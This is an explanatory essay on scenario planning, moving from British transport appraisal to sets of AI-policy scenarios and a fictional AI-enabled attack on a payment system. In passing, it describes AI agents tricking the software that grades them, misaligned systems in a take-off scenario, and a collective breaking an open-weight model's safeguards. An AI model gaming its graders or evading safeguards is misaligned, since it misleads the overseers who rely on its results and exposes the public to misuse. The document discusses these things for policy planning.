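A hypothetical bypass shows why step 3 needs repeating. In the central scenario, 10,000 drivers a day take 40 minutes to cross a town, and the bypass would cut this to 30 minutes, saving a total of 100,000 minutes a day. In a second scenario, more people work from home, so only 8,000 drivers make the trip and the roads are clearer. The bypass would then cut the journey from 33 minutes to 28, saving 40,000 minutes a day.

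An analyst who reused the 40-minute journey from the central scenario would credit the bypass with saving 12 minutes per driver, or 96,000 minutes in total, but most of that saving would come from people staying at home.

Step 5 usually produces a benefit-cost ratio, the value of the benefits divided by the cost. Rohr and Batley suggest also reporting outcomes such as safety and carbon emissions separately, since a road may do well on one and badly on another. They also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. For example, an analyst who has tested a scheme against weak economic growth may not need to discount its future benefits more heavily for the same risk. Rohr and Batley prefer scenarios to the heavier discount because a promoter who can see where a scheme fails has a reason to redesign it.

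### The Common Analytical Scenarios

The British government gives promoters of transport schemes seven national scenarios, called the Common Analytical Scenarios, and a core scenario to compare them with. The core scenario uses central official projections and includes only policies that are firm and funded. The Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026) lists the assumptions behind each scenario and gives an example of how one scheme's benefit-cost ratio might vary across them.

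| Scenario | Main difference from the core | Example ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1.5 |
| High economy | GDP 28% higher in 2050; UK population reaches 85.4 million | 2.1 |
| Low economy | GDP 21% lower in 2050; UK population reaches 67.9 million | 1.1 |
| Regional | Growth shifts away from London, the South-East and the East of England | 2.0 |
| Behavioural change | More home working and online shopping; fewer young people hold licences | 1.2 |
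| Technology | Self-driving vehicles make up half the fleet by 2047; electric cars spread quickly | 2.0 |
| Vehicle-led decarbonisation | Electric vehicles spread quickly and stay cheaper to run | 1.8 |
| Mode-balanced decarbonisation | Electric vehicles spread quickly but cost as much to run as petrol and diesel ones | 1.4 |

The department rates a benefit-cost ratio between 1 and 1.5 as low value for money, between 1.5 and 2 as medium, and between 2 and 4 as high. The example scheme's benefits exceed its costs in all eight cases, so it is a robust option for a minister who requires only that. It fails in three of the cases if the minister requires at least medium value. In the same example, varying the construction cost moves the ratio between 0.8 and 2.2, a wider range than all the demand scenarios produce, so a promoter who tested only the scenarios would miss the larger risk.

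The Department for Transport used an earlier version of these assumptions for its 2022 projections. Traffic grows in every scenario between 2025 and 2060, by 8 per cent under behavioural change and 54 per cent in the technology scenario. The technology scenario has the most traffic, but the high economy scenario has the smallest fall in greenhouse-gas emissions, at 38 per cent, because it assumes a slower switch to electric vehicles. A planner who tested a policy only in the scenario with the most traffic would therefore miss the highest emissions.

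The Department for Transport asks promoters for more analysis where a scheme costs more, would last longer or is close to the boundary between two value categories. Schemes under £50 million generally count as low impact and those over £500 million as high impact. Promoters do not have to model all seven scenarios for every scheme, but even the smallest scheme needs a written discussion of whether its value would rise or fall in each scenario, and why.

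Promoters may also write their own scenarios, provided these are "sufficiently stretching". Growth in traffic or trips must be at least 50 per cent higher or lower than in the core scenario, so if core growth is 22 per cent, the high scenario needs at least 33 per cent and the low scenario 11 per cent or less. To find these scenarios, promoters have to consider how their own scheme could fail as well as succeed. They write five to eight short narratives about what would have to be true for the scheme to fall into the highest or lowest value category, and keep the most extreme at each end.

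Even a scenario designed to test extremes can become outdated. When the Department for Transport released its scenarios in 2022, the behavioural change scenario had the lowest travel demand. It assumed that the pandemic would speed up existing trends such as home working, but the short-term effect on travel has been smaller than the scenario indicated. The department now tells promoters not to rely on this scenario as their lower bound and recommends the low economy scenario instead.

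The guidance is less consistent about probability. Officials describe the scenarios as equally plausible futures that give no information about likelihood. But they also ask analysts to use the results to rate how likely a scheme is to fall in each value category, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Analysts cannot derive that rating from the scenarios alone, because the seven scenarios were chosen to stress-test a scheme and are not a random sample of futures. A high ratio in four of them does not mean a four-in-seven chance of high value. An analyst who gives such a rating should state where the likelihoods came from.

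The core scenario is also disputed. The Department for Transport keeps it as the best basis for a decision on current evidence, and argues that it stops promoters from picking whichever scenario makes their scheme look best. Rohr and Batley report that critics disagree, saying a central forecast has little foundation under deep uncertainty and anchors decisions to one future. They also mention a compromise proposed in Ben Bernanke's 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England: keep the central forecast, but give it less emphasis and publish alternative scenarios beside it.

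### Opening out and closing down

Transport researchers use "opening out" to mean widening the range of futures that planners consider, and "closing down" to mean narrowing it again to what matters for a particular decision. Planners need to open out because a minister who sees only one forecast may commit to a road that few people use. They then need to close down because the minister cannot make a decision from forty futures without a way to compare them.

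Adding new topics to a set of scenarios does not necessarily widen the range of outcomes it covers. By 2018 the national forecasts included electric vehicles and a continuing fall in the number of trips people make, neither of which forecasters had considered in 1989. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts was narrower than in 1989. This is partly because forecasters varied fewer factors together. In 2013 they had combined low population growth with low income growth and expensive oil, and high population growth with high income growth and cheap oil. In 2018 they varied population separately from income and oil prices, so its effect could not add to theirs.

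Hidden policy assumptions can distort a scenario too. The highest traffic growth in the 2018 forecasts came from a scenario in which zero-emission vehicles covered 97 per cent of the distance driven by cars and vans in 2050, with no change in taxes. Drivers would have paid almost no fuel duty, and a government is unlikely to lose so much revenue without replacing it. The current set deals with this in its two decarbonisation scenarios. The running costs of zero-emission vehicles stay low in one and rise to match those of petrol and diesel vehicles in the other.

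Transport planners have held many scenario exercises but have found it harder to use the results in decisions. Typically, a team explores several futures early on, and the officials who later design and appraise the scheme go back to a forecast. Rohr and Batley found a growing literature on scenarios in transport planning but very little on their use in modelling and appraisal. They assembled 117 possibly relevant papers and reports, kept 22 for review, and both gave the top mark for relevance to only two.

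Computing time is part of the reason. Testing one option under the core scenario and seven others, for two forecast years, with and without the scheme, takes 32 model runs. Comparing three options takes 64, even if they share do-minimum runs. Detailed transport models are slow, and analysts have to prepare the data for each run.

Simpler models would allow more tests but with less detail. Rohr and Batley describe work for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission by Ives and colleagues, who ran 12 scenarios through a fast model linking transport to energy, water and waste, and compared some of the results with those of the department's own models. Over 25 years, rail journeys grew by 11 to 27 per cent in the fast model and 11 to 33 per cent in the department's. For roads, growth was 30 to 45 per cent in the fast model and 21 to 34 per cent in the department's. Ives and colleagues called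 the results broadly comparable, especially after allowing for differences in the inputs. That seems generous for roads, where the two ranges barely overlap. One likely reason for the gap is that only the fast model included self-driving vehicles. A fast model looks suitable for finding where an option might fail, and a detailed one could then check the cases that matter.

Norwegian planners have tried to link scenarios more closely to decisions, and ran into the same limits. In a study that Rohr and Batley summarise, the road administration and other transport bodies set goals for cutting emissions and worked backwards to find policies that could meet them. They compared a path that relied on new technology, one that restricted travel, one that charged transport users for cost-effective measures, and a mixture. They used four kinds of model to estimate the effects on travel, emissions and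 the economy. But the team had too little time and money left to model how the paths would perform under the critical uncertainties, so it assessed this qualitatively.

Two other Norwegian studies recommended a common set of scenarios like the British one, to save each municipality from building its own. Britain's Department for Transport, meanwhile, is moving away from its fixed set. Its *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* (2025) announced that the December 2025 update would be the last in the current format. Users had reported that the scenarios did not suit every scheme and that the 2022 versions were out of date. The department also wants better coverage of walking and cycling, freight and new forms of transport. A common set makes schemes easier to compare, but a cycle path and a motorway depend on different uncertainties. The department plans to keep a core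 scenario and some form of high and low scenarios while it develops more flexible guidance over several years.

Planners have no agreed standard for judging the results, however much computing time they have. Rohr and Batley found wide agreement that infrastructure should be robust across several plausible futures, but they found no agency that set out how to measure robustness. This gap matters because different decision rules can favour different options. They also found no agreement on how many scenarios to use. Australian guidance asks for at least one alternative, the European Investment Bank uses a base case and two others, and a paper for Transport for Greater Manchester recommends two to four detailed scenarios.

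Rohr and Batley found no paper that showed how scenario analysis had affected a decision. Their search covered only 22 documents, many of them government reports without formal peer review, so an effect may exist that nobody has published. Researchers have tested whether scenarios change planners' judgement, for instance in a field experiment with freight-transport planners, but a change in judgement does not always change what gets built. Rohr and Batley recommend a formal evaluation of the Common Analytical Scenarios. The British system shows that a government can use scenarios routinely, but without such an evaluation it is unclear whether they lead to better roads.

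### Thames Estuary 2100

Planners can sometimes commit to the first steps of a plan and postpone other decisions until they know more. The Department for Transport describes one such method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in which planners map alternative sequences of actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. In a related method, they carry out an initial plan and monitor events for triggers that call for a response.

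Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal flooding, is a well-known British example. Under the plan, the agency can act without yet knowing how far the sea will rise by the end of the century. It can maintain and raise existing defences first, and decide later whether to improve the Thames Barrier or build a new one. It monitors sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators, and can bring decisions forward or push them back when it reviews the plan.

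A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a barrier gives adequate protection until the sea has risen by 90 centimetres, and that planning and building a replacement takes 20 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, it will rise another 20 centimetres during the work, so the agency has to start at 70 centimetres. If the rate doubles, the agency has to start at 50. In general, the trigger is T = L − rt, where L is the level at which the defence stops being adequate, r is the rate of rise and t is the time needed to replace it.

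The agency therefore needs to track how fast the sea is rising as well as how high it is. Before the trigger is reached, it also has to keep land free for a new barrier and finish the early design work, because shortening the construction time lets it wait longer for evidence. This flexibility costs money because the land cannot be used for anything else in the meantime. It is worth paying for when the later decision is expensive, hard to reverse and likely to benefit from better information.

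### What carries over to AI

Governments preparing for advanced AI also have to make long-term commitments while experts dispute what will drive change. A power station built for data centres will outlast many generations of AI models, and specialists disagree about the pace of AI progress at least as much as transport planners disagree about self-driving cars.

Comparing the same scenario with and without a policy is the part of transport practice most worth copying in AI governance. Suppose a government considers licensing AI developers and finds that serious incidents are rare in its slow-progress scenario. It cannot attribute that result to licensing until it has estimated how many incidents the same scenario would have without licensing. Otherwise, a policy can look useless in a scenario with many incidents, even if it prevented far more harm there than in a scenario with few.

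Officials could also ask, as the department does, what would have to be true for a scheme to be poor value. For licensing, one answer might be that inspectors cannot recognise a dangerous model. A scenario could start from that answer and would take little effort to write. The rule that analysis should grow with the size of the decision would also help, since a staff exercise needs less scrutiny than a national licensing law.

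Transport planning's numerical estimates are much harder to transfer to AI policy, which has no tested model like those that transport analysts check against observed journeys. An official who calculated a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 for an AI law would be presenting a guess as a measurement. It would be more honest to state which outcomes would improve or worsen in each scenario, and by roughly how much where evidence exists.

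The method also works best when the policy does not alter the scenario. A bypass does not affect national population growth, so analysts can assume the same growth with and without it. But a licensing law in a country with leading AI companies could change how fast AI develops, and the scenarios may differ in exactly that respect. Officials would then have to hold constant the conditions on the day the law takes effect, such as the state of the technology and the plans of rival countries, and let the pace of progress differ with and without the law.

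Transport scenarios can stay in use for years because fleets and travel habits usually change slowly. The department projects traffic at five-year intervals and is taking several years to replace its scenario guidance. AI officials may need to revise their assumptions several times in that period. Rapid change also makes the trigger formula harder to use. If capabilities advance quickly and a new regulator takes three years to set up, officials may need to start before there is any clear sign of danger.

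A transport promoter also knows which documents to submit, how the department values an hour of travel time and what benefit-cost ratio counts as high value for money. AI policy has no such settled procedure, so scenario work can more easily remain separate from the decision. Before anyone starts writing, a ministry that commissions AI scenarios should therefore name the decision they are for, the official who will make it and when it is due.

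## How a set of AI scenarios is built

A ministry that knows which decision it has to make must still choose which futures to test that decision against. If nine things about AI are uncertain and each can turn out one of two ways, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible futures, but busy officials will read about five. Scenario builders can narrow these down in several ways, and each method leaves out something different.

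### Two axes, four worlds

In the simplest method, builders pick the two uncertainties they consider most important, give each two extreme values and combine them into four scenarios. For the grid story, the uncertainties could be whether data-centre demand grows quickly or slowly and whether grid connections are scarce or plentiful. The energy minister's gas shortage belongs in the scenario with fast growth and scarce connections. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) takes this kind of approach to 2030, with AI advances and trends in talent as its two drivers.

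Readers can remember four worlds and see at once how they differ. But if a team starts with nine yes-or-no uncertainties and uses two to define the worlds, seven remain open, so each world covers 128 possible futures. The team settles those seven as it writes, often without telling the reader. Nine uncertainties also form 36 possible pairs, and a different pair would produce four different worlds.

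The two axes may also affect each other. Developers who cannot get a grid connection usually build less, so a scenario that combines fast growth with scarce connections has to explain how the growth happens. In the grid story, the explanation is on-site gas turbines. A team without such an explanation still has to write a scenario for that combination to complete the set of four.

### Morphological analysis

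Morphological analysis keeps more uncertainties. Builders list the values each uncertainty can take, form every combination, and remove those that contradict themselves, comparing values in pairs to save effort. Nine yes-or-no uncertainties produce 512 combinations but need only 144 checks, because there are 36 pairs of uncertainties and each has four possible pairs of values. Ruling out one pair of values removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Some contradictions involve three values and don't show up in any pair, but checking every triple would take 672 checks, more than reading all 512 combinations.

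The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method to build a set of advanced AI scenarios published in July 2025. It wanted to go beyond two axes and cited Norwegian security planning as an earlier success.

The Centre started with 25 parameters, although the tables on its methodology page list only 22. Each had to be able to change a major decision, such as where billions in investment go. The Centre then kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It set aside "upstream" factors such as a global recession, which would affect AI mainly through funding, and "downstream" ones such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

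Leaving out downstream factors avoids counting the same uncertainty twice, but it also means that unemployment, probably a labour ministry's first concern, doesn't distinguish one scenario from another.

The nine remaining parameters are yes-or-no questions with stated thresholds:

| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably complete common office tasks of more than five steps, and roughly match people on all relevant tests of agency |
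| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Developers have a method that keeps AI systems to their goals even when humans can no longer judge the work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
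| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least one year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating rivalry | The US and China have both launched very large state projects to win an AI race |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on the most advanced models |

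The Centre lists four exclusions, with a reason and a coding for each:

1. **No automated research and no scalable alignment.** Less capable systems make alignment less critical.
2. **A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a safety agreement.** The Centre assumed that the first two could not both be true unless countries coordinated development.
3. **Powerful open-weight models and no guardrails.** The Centre wanted to concentrate on the cases most relevant to policy.
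4. **Escalating rivalry without automated research.** Governments would be unlikely to make AI a security priority without very fast gains.

Treating these exclusions as forbidden combinations leaves 210 of the 512 futures. Exclusions 1 and 4 involve automated research, alignment and rivalry. If AI research is automated, all four combinations of alignment and rivalry are allowed. If it is not, alignment must be "yes" and rivalry "no", which adds one more combination, for a total of five. Exclusion 2 removes one of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement, leaving seven. Exclusion 3 removes one of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails, leaving three. No exclusion involves useful agents, so both values remain. The groups share no parameters, so the counts multiply: 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

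### What a reader can check

Two of the exclusions do not match the definitions in the table. In explaining exclusion 2, the Centre describes a narrow US lead as at least one year ahead of China, but the table defines it as less than one year. Under the Centre's description, the exclusion would rule out a future in which an American company is the clear front-runner and there is no safety agreement, which is odd because nothing about that future is contradictory.

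The exclusion makes more sense under the table's definition. An American front-runner would be at least a year ahead of every Chinese developer, so the US lead could not also be narrow. But a Chinese front-runner would fit both descriptions, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. The exclusion therefore removes every future in which a Chinese developer leads by at least a year without a global agreement. A reader who thinks this could happen can drop the exclusion, which brings the total to 2 × 5 × 8 × 3 = 240.

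The coding of exclusion 3 contradicts its explanation. The Centre writes that it left out powerful open-weight models *without* large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers. But it coded the exclusion as open-weight models with guardrails set to "no", which is the case where misuse does happen. The published stories match the explanation. In one of them, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a downloadable model, uncensored versions circulate, and hackers use them for a wave of attacks. Even the corrected coding would be imperfect, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools and doesn't mention open-weight models.

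Exclusion 1 creates a different problem by deleting the slow futures in which nobody has solved alignment. Every remaining slow future therefore includes a solution to one of the hardest problems in AI. The Centre's own slow-progress story includes no such solution, and its AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. If alignment matters less when progress is slow, the coding should instead merge the slow futures with and without a solution.

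None of these corrections changes the count of 210, because each reading removes the same number of combinations. Readers can find the mismatches only because the Centre published its definitions and codings alongside its reasons, which few scenario writers do. The mistakes are a reason to publish the working, since a team that made the same mistakes but kept its working private would look more rigorous than the Centre without being so.

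The later steps are harder to check. The Centre grouped the surviving combinations into about ten archetypes by judging which differences mattered for decisions. It wanted no more than ten, to keep the set usable. It did not publish which combinations went into which archetype. Its one worked example, about US–Chinese competition, has an ellipsis in place of the parameter values.

Twenty experts then reviewed the drafts. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep the group independent of commercial interests. In the first draft, the arms-race story led to acute conflict. After some reviewers argued that rival states might instead settle into a long stand-off, the Centre wrote both endings.

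The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place them on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, and admit that they have not defined these precisely. The Centre had set out to improve on this two-axis format and ended up using it, though only to orient readers. A minister who sees only the chart could easily miss that the scenarios also differ in alignment and misuse.

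The Centre also estimated the computing power of the largest training run in each story and a score for how well AI performs research tasks. It advises readers to compare the curves across scenarios and not rely on any single value. That is sensible, because the writers derived the figures largely from the stories, so the curves are not independent evidence for them.

### The UK government's 2023 set

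The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) combines morphological analysis with expert workshops. The office, which advises UK ministers, developed the scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the government published them in April 2025.

Researchers and experts first identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The office tested every outcome against every other and removed the least coherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

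The extremes were only a device for narrowing the choice, and the office called them unrealistically binary. In the final set it placed each scenario on five sliders from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Slider | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
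| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The sliders restore some of the detail that the yes-or-no stage removed, and they let an official compare five scenarios in a minute. However, the scores have no unit, so a 4 for safety means only that AI is safer in that scenario than in one that scores 3. Any two scenarios also differ on at least three sliders, so if a policy works in one and fails in the other, an official can't tell which difference was responsible.

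The expert vote helped produce a varied set, but it did not select for likelihood. Experts in the workshops thought low capability fitted best with weaker safety and open access. They expected open access because open-source developers would catch up if the leading companies stalled. AI Disappoints, however, combines low capability with closely controlled access and a safety score of 4. The scenario may still be possible, but the five finalists were not necessarily the five most plausible combinations.

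The office involved more than 70 people from industry, academia and government. Unlike the Centre, it included industry, which brought in people who build the systems but also people with a commercial interest in how governments see them. The summit left little time, and the office warned that its quick development and review might have missed evidence or perspectives.

The office wrote the narratives "policy off", meaning that they contain no new action by the UK government. An official who wants to test a licensing law needs a scenario without that law, because otherwise the test would count the law's effects twice. The office acknowledged the drawback that no government would do nothing until 2030. Policy-off narratives also need updating, because each new law moves the real starting point further from the one in the text.

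The office also deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. Most of the experts it consulted believed that good outcomes would require policy, so a benign policy-off scenario would have assumed away the need for it. The office also wanted the scenarios to challenge officials. Sarma and colleagues offer some support for this choice. They argue from experience that plans for harder futures often produce tools that also work in easier ones, and that planners tend to settle on comfortable futures.

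That argument is stronger for some policies than for others. A team of AI evaluators hired for a dangerous future would still be useful in a mild one, but a strict licensing system could do little there except slow down harmless products. With the invented scores for all three scenarios, minimax regret selects building capacity. Without the plateau, the mildest scenario for a government that waits, the largest regrets become 24 for waiting, 8 for capacity and 1 for licensing, so the rule selects licensing. A government whose set has no benign scenario should add one before it adopts restrictive policies.

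The design can also affect the findings. The office concluded that stronger international collaboration was a "low regret" policy because problems were harder to manage in its scenarios when countries acted separately. Collaboration may well be a good policy, but global cooperation is limited in every scenario (none scores above 3), so the set cannot show what stronger collaboration would achieve or where it would fail.

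### The OECD's single scale

A third set concentrates on a single uncertainty. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ask only how capable AI will be. They describe four courses to 2030:

- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does tasks that take a person hours, but it makes errors and needs detailed instructions and review.
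- **Progress slows.** AI handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days, and people check its important decisions.
- **Progress continues.** AI completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, within limits that people set.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own plans towards broad goals. Robots handle complex work but mostly remain behind people.

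Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of nine capabilities, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation. It also has two variants with different scores. "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", for example, are both versions of continued progress. The variants allow for AI that improves faster at some things than others, which a single scale would hide. A health ministry could find that its plan for hospital robots fails in a digital-only future even though AI is otherwise advancing quickly.

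Hobbs and colleagues built the set from a literature review, expert interviews, foresight exercises and extrapolations of past trends. They assigned no probabilities and concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out any of the four scenarios. The experts they consulted agreed, and had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

The four scenarios are easy to compare because they differ along one dimension, and other organisations can use them as a baseline for their own work. They don't cover who controls the systems, whether rival states cooperate or how many firms adopt AI. A minister deciding on export controls or competition law would have to add those factors and once again choose among combinations.

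### Generating scenarios by computer

Crossing factors produces a description of an end state, and somebody still has to work out how the world gets there. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, have a computer search for the chain of events. Their program, also called Polyscene, does not use a language model. It applies explicit rules, in four steps:

1. An analyst writes down who can act, what each actor can do, what must be true before an action is possible and what it changes.
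2. The analyst states what the organisation cares about, what each actor wants and which outcomes distinguish one scenario from another (the "drivers").
3. A script sets the starting position for a chosen date, using news and other data.
4. The program searches every chain of events up to a maximum length and returns one for each different outcome it can reach.

A chain of events counts as a scenario only if it meets several conditions. Each actor's move must serve its aims, respond to a move against it, or prepare for a later move that does either. The events must connect, and the facts must be consistent. By the end, something the organisation cares about must have changed, and the outcome must differ from what the organisation expected.

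Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. The rules allow 14 chains of up to three events, and two pass all the tests. In one, war breaks out, an oil importer resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. The program rejects the future that Shell expected, with a united cartel and no war, because it challenges nothing. A planner would have to add it by hand, as with the benign worlds missing from the British set.

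The larger test covered six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They form 15 pairs, and since each pair can be at war or not, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. Starting from 1 January 2021 with chains of up to five events, the program returned eight outcomes. Five pairs were at war in at least one of them, and three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other ten pairs, which were at peace in all eight outcomes, had not fought.

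This is better than chance, since five pairs picked at random would include all three wars about once in 45 attempts. But chance is a low standard, because the starting data already rated Iran as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and an informed observer in 2021 might have named the same wars. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test.

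The scenarios' storylines are less convincing than their outcomes. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support against Russia. In a second case study, on shipping, the program correctly had container lines avoiding the Suez Canal, but in its scenario the cause was a blockage that the authorities later cleared. Attacks on ships in the Red Sea caused the real diversion, which began in late 2023. A manufacturer might prepare differently for the two, since a cleared canal usually reopens within days while attacks can continue for years.

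Polyscene also leaves out any outcome that needs a longer chain than the limit allows. The Suez scenarios missed the factory shutdowns of January 2024 because a shutdown required more than five events. Raising the limit from five events to seven increased the number of war outcomes from 8 to 11, but took more time and memory. The scenarios also can't include events that are missing from the model. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by train, but the model had no railway.

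Neither case study concerns AI governance, where the modelling would be harder. For the war study, Abdelwahed and colleagues could draw on an established catalogue of the ways states interact. They had no such catalogue for shipping, so they assembled 17 types of action from five sources and chose each action's conditions and effects themselves. An analyst modelling AI companies and regulators would probably have to do the same, guessing, for example, what makes a company delay a release. The program would apply those guesses consistently even if they were wrong.

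Language models can draft scenarios without any such model, and their prose reads more smoothly, but Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that these drafts often contradict themselves and may contain invented facts. *Polyscene*, by contrast, produces bare lists of events that someone has to turn into a readable account. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes using generative AI to simulate the effects of policies at a scale that would otherwise cost too much. The paper requires the work to start from data that members of the public and experts have assessed, not from data that a language model produced.

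An AI ministry could reasonably have a program look for combinations or chains that its staff overlooked, and have people judge whether each one makes sense. Workshops typically produce only three to five narratives, and this would widen the range without asking officials to trust a story because a computer found it.

### How quickly a set becomes outdated

The British set of 2023 is now a historical document. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026, about 31 months after the summit and less than 14 months after the first set's publication. The main differences are in what the two sets assume about capability:

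| | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents at the time of writing | Could do only fairly basic tasks alone | Already worked with high autonomy |
| Slowest progress by 2030 | Systems answer requests under human oversight | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Fastest progress by 2030 | First general AI; superintelligence is a "wildcard", possible but unlikely | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

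The low end of the old capability scale was the first part to become outdated. It described systems limited to "call and response", and the 2023 report left open whether truly autonomous agents would exist by 2030. By February 2026, according to figures from the research organisation METR cited by the Government Office for Science, leading models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The office cautions that this applies to one kind of task and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere. Even so, anyone testing a policy against the capability level in AI Disappoints was now testing it against a world that could not occur unless AI systems lost abilities they already had.

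At the other end, runaway progress became a core scenario in 2026. In 2023 the office offered superintelligence as an optional shock for testing plans, so an official who used only the five main narratives could have skipped that kind of future entirely. The 2026 set has five core scenarios, including Take-Off, in which misaligned systems pose severe risks.

Other parts lasted much better. The office reviewed its five critical uncertainties and kept them with small changes. The largest change was to separate AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. The first report's expectation that a few companies would dominate the frontier still holds in the second. But the office rewrote the whole evidence base. It seems that a good list of uncertainties can last for years, much longer than descriptions of what AI can do.

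The office tried to make the new set more durable by describing outcomes in 2030, such as the tasks at which people still have an advantage, rather than the progress of particular models. It also added a principle that the set should balance risks and opportunities. One of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth, has an economic boom, mostly secure systems and many new jobs, and is much closer to a benign world than anything in the first set. But because the scenarios describe distant outcomes, an official in 2027 can't easily tell whether one has already become impossible.

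The Centre's year-by-year stories are easier to check but become outdated faster. In Plateau, investors withdraw and capabilities have levelled off further by late 2026. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science described nearly the opposite. Capabilities had improved dramatically, and the largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't rule out a plateau in 2028, and the Centre never predicted one for 2026. But its story now needs new dates and a higher starting level of capability. A reader who takes the old version as current would prepare for systems weaker than those already on sale.

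The OECD set has a milder form of the same problem. It describes a stall at roughly the level of October 2025, when its evidence ends, so any later progress rules out that exact scenario. A stall that began today would leave governments with more capable systems than those Hobbs and colleagues described.

How often a set needs revising depends on how fast AI changes. Hobbs and colleagues report that the length of software task AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 3.3 in one year and about 21 over the 31 months between the UK summit and the new set. Growth since then has, if anything, been faster. The Centre took eight months to build its set, although it believes that even one or two months can substantially change the expected course of AI.

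No government can rewrite its scenarios every two months, and departments that have just trained staff on one set would resist a new one. It would be better to check the capability assumptions about every six months and rebuild the set only when something makes it outdated, such as real systems passing the low end of a scale, a yes-or-no parameter being settled, or a wildcard starting to look like a serious possibility. The Centre's parameter for useful agents would be one of the first to check, since it requires reliable work on tasks of more than five steps and roughly human-level results on tests of agency.

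Polyscene could make part of the revision faster, because a script can update the starting position and rerun the search on the same day. The analyst would still have to notice when actors gain new options, as with the missing railway in Panama. Whoever revises the scenarios should also date each version and keep the old ones available, so that a department can see which of its plans still rest on assumptions from 2023.

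## Which features of a narrative help its readers prepare

A finance ministry official who reads that "AI-enabled attackers disrupt the national payment system" can agree that this might happen and still not know what to do about it. Scenario sets contain many such sentences. In one of the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios, for example, severe misuse of AI, including cyber-attacks on British public services and infrastructure, adds to a feeling that AI does more harm than good.

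The passage below describes an attack on a payment system in enough detail for a ministry to use in planning. The country and the events are imaginary. The words in brackets show how sure the writer is of a claim.

> By early 2028, criminals can use AI agents to find flaws in old software without expert help (judgement). All the country's banks send wages through one operator, which relies on one software supplier (fact). On Monday 27 March, attackers use a flaw in the supplier's software to change account numbers in the month's wage files. The operator discovers this at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, cannot tell which files are sound and stops all wage payments. The ministry's emergency plan assumes that backups will restore payments within four hours, but the backups contain the same altered files. Four million people expect their wages on Friday. The banks offer to pay everyone last month's amount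 if the state covers any losses, and the finance minister has 30 hours, until 4 p.m. on Thursday, to decide. If she agrees, most people get their wages on time, and the state loses some money on those who have since left their jobs (probable). If she refuses, or has no legal power to agree, many households miss rent payments and people rush to withdraw cash (speculation). Similar attacks on smaller payment firms in 2027 would be an early sign.

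Each addition gives somebody in the ministry a task:

| Feature | In the passage | What the ministry can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | A software flaw leads to altered files, then to a halt in payments | Plans: find a step to block, for example by keeping older backups offline |
| Actor with a decision | The finance minister must accept or refuse the banks' offer | Authority: ask lawyers whether she may give such a guarantee |
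| Deadline | 4 p.m. on Thursday | Rehearsal: time whether staff can issue a guarantee within 30 hours |
| Observable signs | Attacks on smaller payment firms | Plans: decide who watches for these and whom they tell |
| Visible assumptions | One operator and one supplier | Plans: check each year whether this is still true |
| Levels of confidence | The words in brackets | Resources: spend more on what is well established |
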